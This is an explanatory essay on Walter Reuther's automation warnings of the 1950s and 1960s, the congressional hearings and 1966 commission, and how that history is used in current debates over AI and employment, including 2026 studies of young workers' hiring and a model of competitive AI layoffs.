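# How Walter Reuther's Automation Warnings Are Used in Today's Debates over AI and Jobs

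## What Reuther said about automation and how the scare of his time ended

Walter Reuther (1907–1970) was president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, from 1946 until his death. In the 1950s and 1960s he warned that automation could bring mass unemployment unless the country planned for it and shared its gains. Some people now cite him, or the public alarm of his time, to calm fears about artificial intelligence and jobs, while others do so to support those fears.

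"Automation" was then a new word. Engineers used it to mean linking machines by automatic handling and control so that a few operators could run a whole line. Others later used it for any replacement of human tasks by machines. The public alarm over machines and jobs between about 1955 and 1966 became known as the automation scare. It grew out of an older fear of what economists called technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than the economy finds them other work.

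Reuther had worked in factories himself. When he gave the speech *Peace, Freedom, Social Justice* (1955) to two Toronto clubs, the chairman who introduced him said that Reuther had started in the tool and die room at Ford in 1926. In 1933 he set out with his brother on a tour of eleven countries, working in factories along the way, and came home in 1935 to organize car workers. By 1955 he also headed the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation the UAW belonged to.

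Reuther heard about automatic factories from a scientist before most of the public had heard the word "automation". In August 1949, Norbert Wiener wrote to him unprompted. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He begins the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), by introducing himself and saying that automatic machinery and its social consequences have long concerned him.

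### The testimony of October 1955

Six years later, in October 1955, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report held hearings on automation. In the statement of purpose accompanying the hearing record, *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the subcommittee said that interest had grown "by the week and month" as newspapers and popular magazines ran one startling story after another, most of them asking whether automation was a blessing or a curse.

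Reuther cited an automatic line for making engine blocks in his own industry, where 41 workers now did a job that had once taken 117, a cut of about 65 percent. TIME's *Automation*, the magazine's account of that week, described him as "full of foreboding" and reported his forecast that electronic controls would one day run entire plants, offices and departments across much of industry and commerce. The engine line example shows only how much labor one process saved, not how many engines the company went on to sell or where the other 76 workers went.

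In his best-known warning, Reuther said mass unemployment would follow if the government failed to plan for automation. He told the committee that the government had better start planning before the country drifted "along aimlessly into dislocations and disruptions, mass unemployment and catastrophic depression."

An answer came the next day, from outside the hearings. Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, told a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, that automation had become a "modern bogeyman" and that the fears were "just plain silly." According to TIME, he backed this with figures:

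- The telephone companies had brought in dial phones, and yet the number of operators rose by 159,000, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950.
- The number of accountants rose by 71 percent in the same decade, while office machines improved rapidly.
- The number of auto workers had doubled in 14 years.
- Over 15 years the population had grown by 22 percent and the number of jobs by 35 percent.

Fairless argued that machines raise output and incomes, and that people spend the extra income on medical care, education, restaurants and laundries, which also need workers. This is still the main argument for not worrying about automation. His figures favored it because they start around 1940, when the Depression had not yet ended and roughly one in seven American workers was unemployed. Some of the growth he credited to mechanization was recovery from the Depression.

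Reuther did not oppose automation. In Toronto, a few days before he testified, he called it the second phase of the industrial revolution. In the first phase, machine power had replaced muscle, and now "mechanical judgment" was replacing human judgment. "Is this good or bad?" he asked, and answered, "That depends upon what we do with it." He thought the new abundance, used well, could end poverty, hunger and disease. He even said that Marx and Adam Smith had both been proven wrong, because both assumed that people would always have to fight over scarce goods, whereas the new technology let them cooperate to create plenty and share it.

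Reuther spent only a few minutes of that speech on automation. Most of it was about the Cold War, which affected how he framed the issue. He argued that the world's poor would judge the democracies by whether they turned technical progress into human progress. Mankind, he said, had production "know-how" but lacked the moral "know-why." He looked first to collective bargaining to close that gap. He wanted labor and management to explore the economic facts together and accept their social duties voluntarily, and he warned that where management refused, it created a vacuum that government would have to fill. He expected more from negotiation than the headlines about catastrophic depression might have suggested.

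### What he wanted done

Reuther's general remedy was planning, and he also proposed several specific ones. The best known was the guaranteed annual wage, his demand that employers assure workers a year's income even if they were laid off.

The guarantee was meant to support displaced workers and discourage layoffs. Someone whose job had gone to a machine would keep drawing an income while he retrained or moved, so that his family did not bear the cost of the change. A company that had to pay idle workers would have a reason to spread production evenly over the year and to bring in new machinery slowly enough to find other work for the people it displaced. The union hoped employers would plan well enough to pay out very little.

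Reuther had already won part of this. In June 1955, four months before the hearings, Ford agreed to pay five cents for each hour worked into a fund for laid-off employees. Together with state unemployment benefits, payments from the fund would bring a worker up to 65 percent of his usual take-home pay for the first four weeks and 60 percent after that, for at most 26 weeks. This was well short of a guaranteed annual wage, but a major contract now included the principle that an employer owes something to the workers it lays off.

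Reuther also wanted to keep up incomes for the sake of the whole economy. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in the magazine Dissent, quotes him on a program that would help to assure a "stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the years of transition. The phrase reflects the purchasing-power argument, the claim that replacing paid workers with machines destroys the demand for what the machines make. A much-repeated story about Reuther and robots that cannot buy cars makes the same point.

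At the UAW's 1957 convention in Atlantic City, Reuther announced that the union would demand a shorter workweek with higher take-home pay, moving to four days as fast as possible, first for auto workers and then for all of industry. TIME's *Productivity* recounts that he believed the machines' rising productivity would easily cover the cost, which the magazine doubted. Cutting the week from five days to four at the same weekly pay raises hourly labor costs by a quarter. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year, offsetting that increase takes more than seven years of gains, before any raise.

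### What the subcommittee concluded

The subcommittee, under Representative Wright Patman of Texas, issued its report on 25 November 1955. Over nine days it had heard more than twenty witnesses, including the presidents of General Electric and the Communications Workers of America, a Ford vice president and the Secretary of Labor. Patman and his colleagues wrote that they had passed over what might have been normal differences of emphasis to present as much agreement as they could, which partly explains the report's harmony.

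Still, the Joint Committee on the Economic Report found that "not a single witness raised a voice in opposition to automation," and it added that this was as true of organized labor as of management. The committee thought unions should not be accused of obstruction for looking out for the hardships of displaced workers.

The subcommittee was hopeful about the number of jobs, with reservations. New industries such as electronics were hiring, but they tended to be highly automated from the start, and the subcommittee thought it unwise to assume that they would absorb everyone the older industries let go. It put more faith in the services that grow up around new products, which employ people such as television repairmen, garage mechanics and salesmen. It expected automation to directly affect only a small, though conspicuous, part of the labor force, and to have little effect on people in trade,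 finance and government, including purchasing agents and shipping clerks. Reuther, by contrast, thought automation would affect offices as well as plants.

The subcommittee did expect automation to hurt some workers and towns. A middle-aged worker might find his skill obsolete overnight, and a town might lose its main employer. Witnesses had told the subcommittee that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and that the railroads' change from steam to diesel was partly to blame for persistent joblessness in Altoona, Pennsylvania. But its members worried most about a shortage of workers. Nearly every witness expected too few scientists, technicians and skilled tradesmen, and the subcommittee noted with alarm that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers at almost twice the American rate.

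The businessmen and the union witnesses disagreed about how much the workweek would shrink. Most of the businessmen thought it would hardly shrink because consumers would want so many new products, and some foresaw a labor shortage. The union witnesses expected a marked and continuing reduction. The subcommittee treated the matter as a choice between more leisure and more goods, and objected to shortening hours to share out a reduced amount of work.

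Reuther had asked for planning, but the subcommittee replied that no broad new economic legislation appeared necessary because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the federal government to promoting high employment and purchasing power. Its chief recommendation was to keep the economy prosperous so that people who lost one job could find another. It also called for more secondary and higher education, programs in towns with chronic unemployment, and a better public employment service. It came closer to the unions on who should pay, advising industry to accept the human costs of displacement and retraining "as charges against the savings from the introduction of automation," though no law required industry to do so.

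The labor force was growing by more than three-quarters of a million people a year. The subcommittee also said that its appraisal "would have to be greatly revised" if it became apparent that automation was on balance reducing these newcomers' chances of work.

### Weak demand or automation?

Within three years, rising unemployment had reopened the question. The unemployment rate averaged 4.4 percent in 1955 and 6.8 percent in the recession year of 1958. It fell only to 5.5 percent in the recovery, then rose to 6.7 percent in 1961. Each upswing seemed to leave more people out of work than the last. Reuther kept pressing his case, and in 1960 he contributed to another congressional study of automation.

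Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed weak demand. He argued that households, businesses and government together were buying less than the economy could produce, so employers had no reason to hire. He wanted to raise spending, mainly by cutting taxes. Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, blamed automation. He argued in 1963 that it had shifted the demand for labor from people with little schooling to people with a great deal. If so, a tax cut would create openings that the unemployed could not fill.

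Killingsworth's evidence was that between 1950 and 1962 the job prospects of the least educated men had worsened while those of college graduates had improved. Heller's side replied that this is normal in a slack economy, because employers with many applicants hire the best educated first, and that the least educated gain the most when business revives. If Killingsworth was right, a large rise in spending should lead to shortages of skilled workers and rising prices while unemployment was still high. On Heller's account, it should reduce unemployment, most of all among the unskilled.

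Reuther's remedies drew on both accounts. Retraining and relocation address the problem Killingsworth described, while the reservoir of purchasing power addresses Heller's. The two accounts are compatible if automation causes unemployment when demand grows too slowly to match rising output per worker. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and the labor force grows by 1 percent, total sales have to grow by about 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, and the faster the machines improve, the faster spending must grow. Someone who accepts this reasoning can take automation very seriously and still prescribe more demand, which is roughly what Reuther did.

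### The 1966 commission report

Congress meanwhile considered creating a commission of experts to study automation. The U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records a hearing on 6 July 1964 at which Senator Joseph Clark called the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor to testify on the proposal. Congress passed the bill that August, and President Johnson appointed the fourteen members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

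Reuther was one of them, along with two other union presidents who had also testified in 1955, Albert Hayes of the Machinists and Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers. The business members included Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and Edwin Land of Polaroid. The other members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Howard Bowen, president of the University of Iowa, was the chairman.

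In *Technology and the American Economy*, published in February 1966, the commission agreed that technical change had sped up, though by less than the headlines suggested. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Excluding farming, the rate since 1947 was only 2.5 percent. The commission found no sign of a break too sharp for the economy to adjust to.

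The commission mostly agreed with Heller on the main dispute. Technology, it wrote, "eliminates jobs, not work." Machines do abolish particular jobs and help to determine who loses them, but unemployment at any time depends chiefly on whether total demand keeps pace with what the economy can produce. The commission considered it a continuing duty of government to keep demand at that pace. The slogan is therefore less comforting than it sounds when quoted alone, because it assumes that government fulfills this duty.

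The commissioners also thought that demand would leave some people without work. They proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs for people whom private employers passed over. They recommended a minimum family income, free public education through two years beyond high school, a computerized national service to match workers with vacancies, and help for families who had to move to find work. Reuther signed the report, and many of these proposals resembled what he had been asking for since the 1950s.

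By then the alarm had largely passed. Congress had cut taxes in early 1964, and from 1965 the war in Vietnam added military orders and drew young men out of the labor market. Unemployment fell from 6.9 percent in February 1961 to 3.8 percent in the month the commission published its report.

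## The argument that the old scare was a false alarm and AI is another

Unemployment was so low by early 1966 that many people concluded the alarm had been a mistake. People who doubt that AI will cause lasting unemployment often begin their argument with that outcome. They usually cite the automation scare in general, or a famous document from it, without mentioning Reuther. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, had made most of their argument by early 1955.

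### Fairless and the $65,000 car

The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organization, printed part of Fairless's address that spring. FEE's *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955) dates the address to 11 February 1955. According to TIME, Reuther had testified to the Joint Committee the day before. The testimony TIME described, including the engine-block line and the warning of "catastrophic depression," therefore came eight months before the October hearings. Fairless spoke before those hearings too, so he was not replying to Reuther's testimony there.

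Fairless's best argument was a thought experiment in which car makers stopped improving their methods in 1908 and then tried to build a 1955 car with the old tools, at 1955 wages. He put the cost at well over $65,000, when an ordinary new Ford sold for about $2,000. Hardly anyone could have bought one, so there would have been few roads and little work in Detroit, the oil fields, the tire plants or the steel mills. In his account, machines reduced the labor needed for each car, competition made car makers pass the saving on to buyers, and sales grew so much that the industry and its suppliers needed more workers than before.

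Fairless also denied that automation was new. In 1784 Oliver Evans had built a water-powered flour mill whose conveyors carried the grain through every stage, much as the new lines in Detroit carried engine blocks. Fairless thought the word itself frightened people. He cited a poll in which factory workers favored more new and improved machines by about three to one, but opposed more automation by three to two.

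Reuther wanted the gains shared, and Fairless argued that they already were. He cited a study by Allen Rucker, which found that output per man-hour in manufacturing rose by 161 percent from 1914 to 1947 and real wages by 157 percent. Unions grew greatly in the later part of that period, so Reuther could have claimed some of the credit for the wage gains. Fairless objected to the guaranteed annual wage, saying it would penalize companies for installing labor-saving machines. TIME set the two men against each other, but the printed text of Fairless's remarks attributes the demand to "some of our labor leaders" and never names Reuther.

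The car example depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Between 1908 and 1955 the car went from a luxury to something most American families owned. Once most families have one, cheaper production cannot multiply sales in the same way. *The CIO Faces Automation* reports that in electronics, output rose by 275 percent between 1947 and 1953 while employment rose by only 40 percent. At the end of 1954, production was about level with its 1953 peak, but the industry employed 9 percent fewer workers. Rapid sales growth had kept jobs growing, and when it stopped, the industry needed fewer people.

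### How people make the case today

Thomas Beck, a former chairman of the Federal Labor Relations Authority, applied Fairless's reasoning to AI in an opinion article for The Washington Times (2026). He thinks history refutes predictions like the warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Beck does not name Reuther, but he quotes President Kennedy's 1962 remark that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation replaced men. He also quotes a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson in which the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution blamed high unemployment on "cybernation," meaning automation run by computers. His most useful evidence is that the big rises in American unemployment since the 1970s followed recessions.

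The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar case in 2018. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* opens with alarming quotations that sound current, then gives their dates, which run from 1927 to 1984. ITIF takes its diagnosis from *The Automation Hysteria*, a 1966 book by the economist George Terborgh, who thought the pessimists kept wrongly assuming that production would grow beyond what people wanted to consume. ITIF concludes that a universal basic income and a tax on robots are bad ideas. It quotes Norbert Wiener, who had written to Reuther, but does not mention Reuther.

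Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, traces the fear that machines will take people's jobs decade by decade, from the 1920s to generative AI. Its entry for the 1950s quotes President Eisenhower, who said in 1955 that such fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless." Reuther does not appear. The newsletter suggests that people keep making the same mistake because it is easier to picture someone losing a job to a machine than many people doing jobs that don't exist yet.

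Both Beck and ITIF rely on the 1964 memorandum, but Beck calls the committee that wrote it social activists and ITIF calls them business leaders. According to Akst's Wilson Quarterly essay *Automation Anxiety*, the members included the economist Robert Heilbroner, the scientist Linus Pauling and the social scientist Gunnar Myrdal. The committee believed that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and wanted every family to have an adequate income as a right. Reuther's program still assumed that nearly everyone would work, but for fewer hours and with more security. The failure of the committee's forecast is therefore weak evidence against his.

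Economists make the comparison more cautiously. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, agrees that companies will run with fewer people, as shoe factories did over the last century. But she calls the idea that this will create a new idle class "borderline absurd," because the jobs exposed to AI employ too few of the country's 170 million workers. She draws her comparison from shoemaking, not from Reuther or the 1950s. She also wants better unemployment insurance and public help for people who move to find work, which is close to what Reuther and the 1966 commission asked for.

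In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026), economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) observe that new jobs made up for lost ones in earlier technological revolutions, but they do not treat this as a forecast. They write that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI.

Put as a chain of reasoning, the false-alarm argument runs:

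1. The warnings of the 1950s and 1960s failed. Machines spread, and mass unemployment did not follow.
2. AI resembles that automation in the ways that matter for employment.
3. The economy will therefore again find work for the people whom machines displace.

The argument rests on a mechanism as well as on past outcomes. Fairless and Beck both say that machines lower costs, which leaves people with more to spend, and that this spending employs others. The pessimists of the 1960s often denied that this could continue. Akst recounts how Heilbroner ridiculed the economist Herbert Simon for thinking that families would find uses for much higher incomes. Simon replied that he had "great respect" for people's ability to think up ways to spend the money. He overestimated how fast incomes would grow, but he was right that people would find ways to spend them.

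### Did the warnings fail?

The Ad Hoc Committee's forecast was wrong. Reuther's is harder to judge because it applied only if the government failed to plan. The economy did well with tax cuts and war spending, but that does not show how it would have done without them.

Someone who thinks the scare was a false alarm can answer that Washington never did most of what Reuther asked. It did not bring in a four-day week, a guaranteed annual wage or a job for everyone private employers turned away. The years 1958 to 1961 also partly tested his warning, because demand was weak while automation went ahead. Unemployment peaked at about 7.5 percent, less than a third of the worst Depression rate. This is good evidence against "catastrophic depression", but much weaker evidence against the milder claim that automation leaves more people out of work when spending grows too slowly.

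National totals also don't show where the losses fell. American makers of motor vehicles and parts employed about 890,000 people in 1955, an exceptional year for sales. That fell to about 610,000 in 1958 and recovered only to about 840,000 by 1965. Between 1955 and 1965, car production rose by about 17 percent, from 7.9 million to 9.3 million, while employment fell by about 5 percent, so the growth in auto jobs that Fairless described had ended.

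The city of Detroit did far worse. It lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, according to the historian Thomas Sugrue in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996). At Ford's River Rouge complex in neighboring Dearborn, the workforce shrank from about 85,000 in 1945 to about 30,000 in 1960.

Automation was only one cause of the job losses. Between 1947 and 1958, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler built 25 new plants in the Detroit area, all in the suburbs, and they also expanded in other states. Smaller makers such as Packard and Hudson shut their Detroit plants. In the recession of 1958, the industry built little more than half as many cars as in 1955. This explains much of that year's drop in jobs, but not the losses that remained after sales recovered.

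Sugrue does not assign automation a percentage of the loss, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so precisely. Ford, for example, moved engine production from the Rouge to a new automated plant near Cleveland. A machinist who lost his job that way lost it to both automation and relocation. Jobs that moved to suburban plants complicate the count further, because a city worker with a car might still be able to get one. Discrimination in hiring and housing often kept Black workers from those jobs.

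Detroit shows that "the economy absorbed the workers" can be true of the United States while a city loses well over a third of its factory jobs. It does not prove that Reuther was right about the country. Some people at the time expected this local damage. Akst quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell, later a member of the 1966 commission, who in 1956 called visions of a jobless population "silly" but thought some places might become "depressed areas" and that many older workers might never again find suitable jobs.

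Akst, who does not mention Reuther either, accepts that the gloomiest writers were wrong but adds that automation did disproportionate harm to less-skilled workers. He cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and 66 percent for men without a high school diploma. Trade and a growing labor force contributed too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of automation, but they make it hard to take the first premise to mean that everyone came out well.

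### Is AI like the automation of the 1950s?

The Joint Economic Committee, which had held the 1955 hearings under an earlier name, returned to the subject in May 2016. One witness, Adam Keiper, editor of the journal The New Atlantis, recalled the 1955 hearings without naming Reuther (Keiper 2016, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*). He said that their participants would recognize many of the worries and proposed solutions of 2016. But he argued that the machines had changed, because people could now hand over ever more of their cognitive work to computers and engineers were building machines that could move about and handle objects by themselves.

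Defenders of the false-alarm view reply that every generation has thought its machines were different. ITIF's list of quotations illustrates this well. Reuther's remark in Toronto about "mechanical judgment" is another example, and it is similar to Keiper's first reason.

The reply shows that people are poor judges of when machines have changed, but not that machines never will. In 1955 a machine that seemed to exercise judgment was following a fixed sequence or a feedback signal, like the thermostat Fairless mentioned. A current language model can write a legal summary and then debug a program without anyone rebuilding it. Beck grants that AI differs because it can do creative work such as writing, analysis and design, though he expects it mostly to help people do their jobs.

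The effect on employment depends on whether displaced people can move into other work. Farm workers moved into factories and then into offices and services, because machines always did a large group of tasks badly. Fairless's laundries and restaurants offered work of that kind. If AI learns new tasks faster than people can move into them, this history is less reassuring. The old pattern could continue if AI remains weak at enough kinds of work, or if people want other people to do that work.

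Keiper thought much depended on how fast AI advances. In one of his scenarios people have time to adapt, and in another the same kind of progress comes too fast. He did not say which was likelier. Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION*, a newsletter post about the 1964 memorandum that also leaves Reuther out, ends with similar uncertainty. It calls the experts of 1964 "SUPER wrong" and then says that working with AI coding agents makes it hard to believe that nothing profound is changing.

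### Young workers in 2026

Employment data can help settle how far AI resembles earlier automation. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP for the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, divided them into five groups, and compared employment by age.

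They found no widespread job loss. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. On this point the evidence so far supports the false-alarm view, although three and a half years is a short time. American unemployment was also low in 1955, three years before it became a serious problem.

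Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups is now about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

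In 1955, the congressional subcommittee said it would have to revise its optimism if automation were reducing opportunities for people entering the labor force. The Stanford figures show an employment gap for such people, though only in some occupations, and do not establish that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of it began before ChatGPT. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also now depend more on how they set up the calculation.

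Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to an earlier version that put the decline at 16 percent. They accept that young workers in these jobs are struggling but call the AI diagnosis flawed. Edwards points to the interest rate increases that began in 2022. When hiring slows, she says, employers can demand more experience for the same job, and beginners lose out. Heller's side gave Killingsworth much the same answer in 1963.

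Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they account for how exposed each occupation is to rate increases. A generally weak economy should also hurt young people in jobs less exposed to AI, but their employment grew. As in the 1960s, a strong recovery would be a good test. If weak demand is the main cause, hiring of young people into AI-exposed occupations should revive along with other hiring.

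*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in French hiring. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

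But fewer people in France are also leaving jobs, and firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. That fits a labor market in which people stay in their jobs and few openings appear, which is hard on newcomers even if the number of jobs holds steady. The comparison between firms could miss jobs that AI replaces, because growing companies may be quicker to adopt it and their growth could offset the losses. For the comparison with the 1950s, the French results are better evidence about who gets hired than about how much work there is.

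The Canadian evidence is the most favorable to the false-alarm view. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how well AI complements their workers. Employment generally grew in all groups between November 2022 and December 2025. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. But it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, whom one would not expect a language model to replace first. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports another Statistics Canada finding, that almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI saw no change in employment.

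MoneySense summarized the conclusion of a newer Statistics Canada study in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49 notes that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots reached the public, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI, which suggests a broader cause. Mehdi and Frenette had already listed several possible causes in January, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. With all these factors affecting hiring, AI could be having a modest effect in Canada that comparisons like these don't detect.

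## Who will buy the cars: the purchasing-power argument

Reuther's best-known remark comes from a story in which Henry Ford II, the head of the Ford Motor Company, shows him around a new automated factory. Ford asks, "How are you going to get those robots to pay your union dues?" Reuther answers, "Henry, how are you going to get them to buy your cars?"

### Where the story comes from

Reuther did claim to have had an exchange like this, but not with Henry Ford II. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations for the website Quote Investigator, looked for its origin. He reported in *Quote in the News* (2014), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Reuther described the other man only as "a company official" or "one of the management people." The earliest trace O'Toole found goes back to a UAW conference on automation in November 1954.

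The conference report printed the story as a short item headed "Parable" and set it in Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, according to O'Toole's 2011 article for Quote Investigator. Later that month, a Connecticut newspaper repeated it with a warning that it might not be true. By March 1956, TIME was describing it as part of the folklore of automation.

Reuther repeated the story to an audience of teachers in November 1956, saying he had visited the plant about three years earlier, and to a Senate subcommittee in January 1958, in slightly different words. O'Toole concluded that Reuther was the source but cites no account from anyone else who was at the plant. The first of O'Toole's examples to name Henry Ford is a Canadian newspaper article from 1979, nine years after Reuther died.

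The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman told the story in a December 2013 Washington Post article that recommended giving people free money. He set it in the 1960s, with Henry Ford II, though he introduced it with "legend has it." The blog It's Simpler Than It Looks (2026) quotes a version, apparently from a later book by Bregman, that keeps the 1960s setting but omits "legend has it."

The story appeared again in February 2026, when Internet Info Agency (2026) wrote that Reuther "famously asked Ford executives" whether robots can buy cars. It was summarizing a more careful article, *If Robots Take the Auto Jobs, Who'll Have Money for a Car?* (Automotive News, 2026). In that article, Lana Payne, president of the Canadian union Unifor, tells a story that "allegedly happened sometime in the 1950s," and the article adds only that some people identify the manager as Henry Ford II. The article also reports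 a forecast that at least one carmaker will assemble cars entirely by machine by 2030, and Hyundai's plan to put humanoid robots to work in Georgia from 2028. Payne finds it hard to believe that robots will replace all car workers.

### From wages to sales

Reuther's reply, whoever he was talking to, implies that automation can reduce demand for what companies sell. Most households live mainly on wages, and companies depend on what households spend. A machine that does a worker's job earns no wage and buys nothing. If a few people lose their jobs to machines and soon find others at similar pay, sales hardly change. But if machines replace people across the economy and comparable jobs don't appear, households have less to spend and sales fall. Companies may then cut more jobs, which reduces spending again.

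Larry Savage, a professor of labor studies at Brock University in Ontario, applies the purchasing-power argument to cars in the Automotive News article. Robots cut costs, he says, but eliminating wages also eliminates "the main source of mass demand for vehicles." He thinks governments may have to intervene. Payne would rather bargain over new technology in contract talks.

Robert Reich, Secretary of Labor under President Clinton, makes the same case about AI without naming Reuther. His 10 July column, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (Reich, 2026), begins with the $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of the year. He says he often asks people in the industry who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and that they have no answer. Some tell him that people will just work fewer hours, but he replies that employers will cut pay along with hours.

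Part of the answer to Reich's question is that other companies buy AI, often because it costs less than staff. But those companies need customers too, so they face the same problem. Reich's column is weaker where it treats the destruction of millions of jobs as certain. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied showed no widespread job loss up to June 2026, so he is describing what would follow if such a loss occurred.

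Reich's remedies all redistribute the gains. He suggests using wealth taxes to fund childcare, elder care and health care, creating a public fund that would own half of all AI shares and pay every citizen a dividend, or taxing the profits of the biggest corporations to finance a basic income.

### Why companies might automate anyway

Companies would seem to have a good reason to avoid mass layoffs if the layoffs would ruin the market for their own products. The investor Nick Hanauer argued from much the same premise at a 2015 event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that robots cannot take all our jobs because "the robots do not eat."

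But no single company decides how much everyone earns. The first Henry Ford introduced the $5 day in 1914, partly, according to Savage, so that workers could afford cars. Third Bit's *When the Algorithm Comes for You*, an essay on AI and work, also credits the idea to Ford, not Reuther. Yet Ford's wages could do little for its own sales, because the company had about 14,000 workers and was making more than 200,000 cars a year. Turnover was a more pressing reason to pay well. In 1913 the company had hired about 52,000 people to keep those 14,000 jobs filled.

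A hypothetical example shows how firms can lose money by replacing workers with AI. Twenty equal firms sell to the same customers. Each firm can save $20,000 by replacing one worker with AI, but that worker then spends $30,000 less, and the lost sales are spread evenly across all twenty firms. If only one firm does this, it loses $1,500 in sales and comes out $18,500 ahead. If all twenty do, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, so each ends up $10,000 worse off.

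| | The other 19 firms keep their workers | The other 19 firms replace one worker each |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its worker** | $0 | −$28,500 |
| **This firm replaces its worker** | +$18,500 | −$10,000 |

Each firm is $18,500 better off replacing its worker, whatever the others do. All twenty therefore do so, and each ends up $10,000 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Foreseeing the loss doesn't prevent it, because a firm that keeps its worker still loses the sales that its rivals' layoffs destroy.

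The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit, but a company that makes fewer goods usually also buys fewer materials. If only 40 cents of each lost dollar were profit, each firm would lose $12,000 and save $20,000, so all the firms would gain, though their suppliers would lose some business. The second assumption is that nobody else's spending rises. If other people's spending, or a new job for the worker, replaced a third of the $30,000 in lost sales, the firms would break even.

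### A formal model

Two economists worked out a general version of this problem in March 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, trace the fear of displacement to economists such as Ricardo and Keynes, not to Reuther, but their model has the same logic as his reply. They write *s* for what a firm saves by automating a task, *ℓ* for the spending that the firms together lose as a result, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. As long as the answers lie between zero and one, then:

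- each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks;
- the share that would give the firms the highest total profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*;
- the gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

The gap arises because each firm counts only its own fraction of the lost spending. A monopolist would count all of it, so the gap would be zero. The gap grows with the number of competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. With very many competitors, the firms automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. They chose these figures to show how the model works, not to estimate any real industry.

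More capable AI widens the gap. When a firm's AI produces more per task than a person does, the firm hopes to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. Falling wages don't close the gap either, because although they make workers cheaper to keep, lower-paid workers also buy less.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. In the twenty-firm example, the tax would be $28,500, the part of the lost spending that falls on the other firms. A firm thinking of replacing its worker would then expect to lose $10,000 instead of gaining $18,500, so it would keep the worker.

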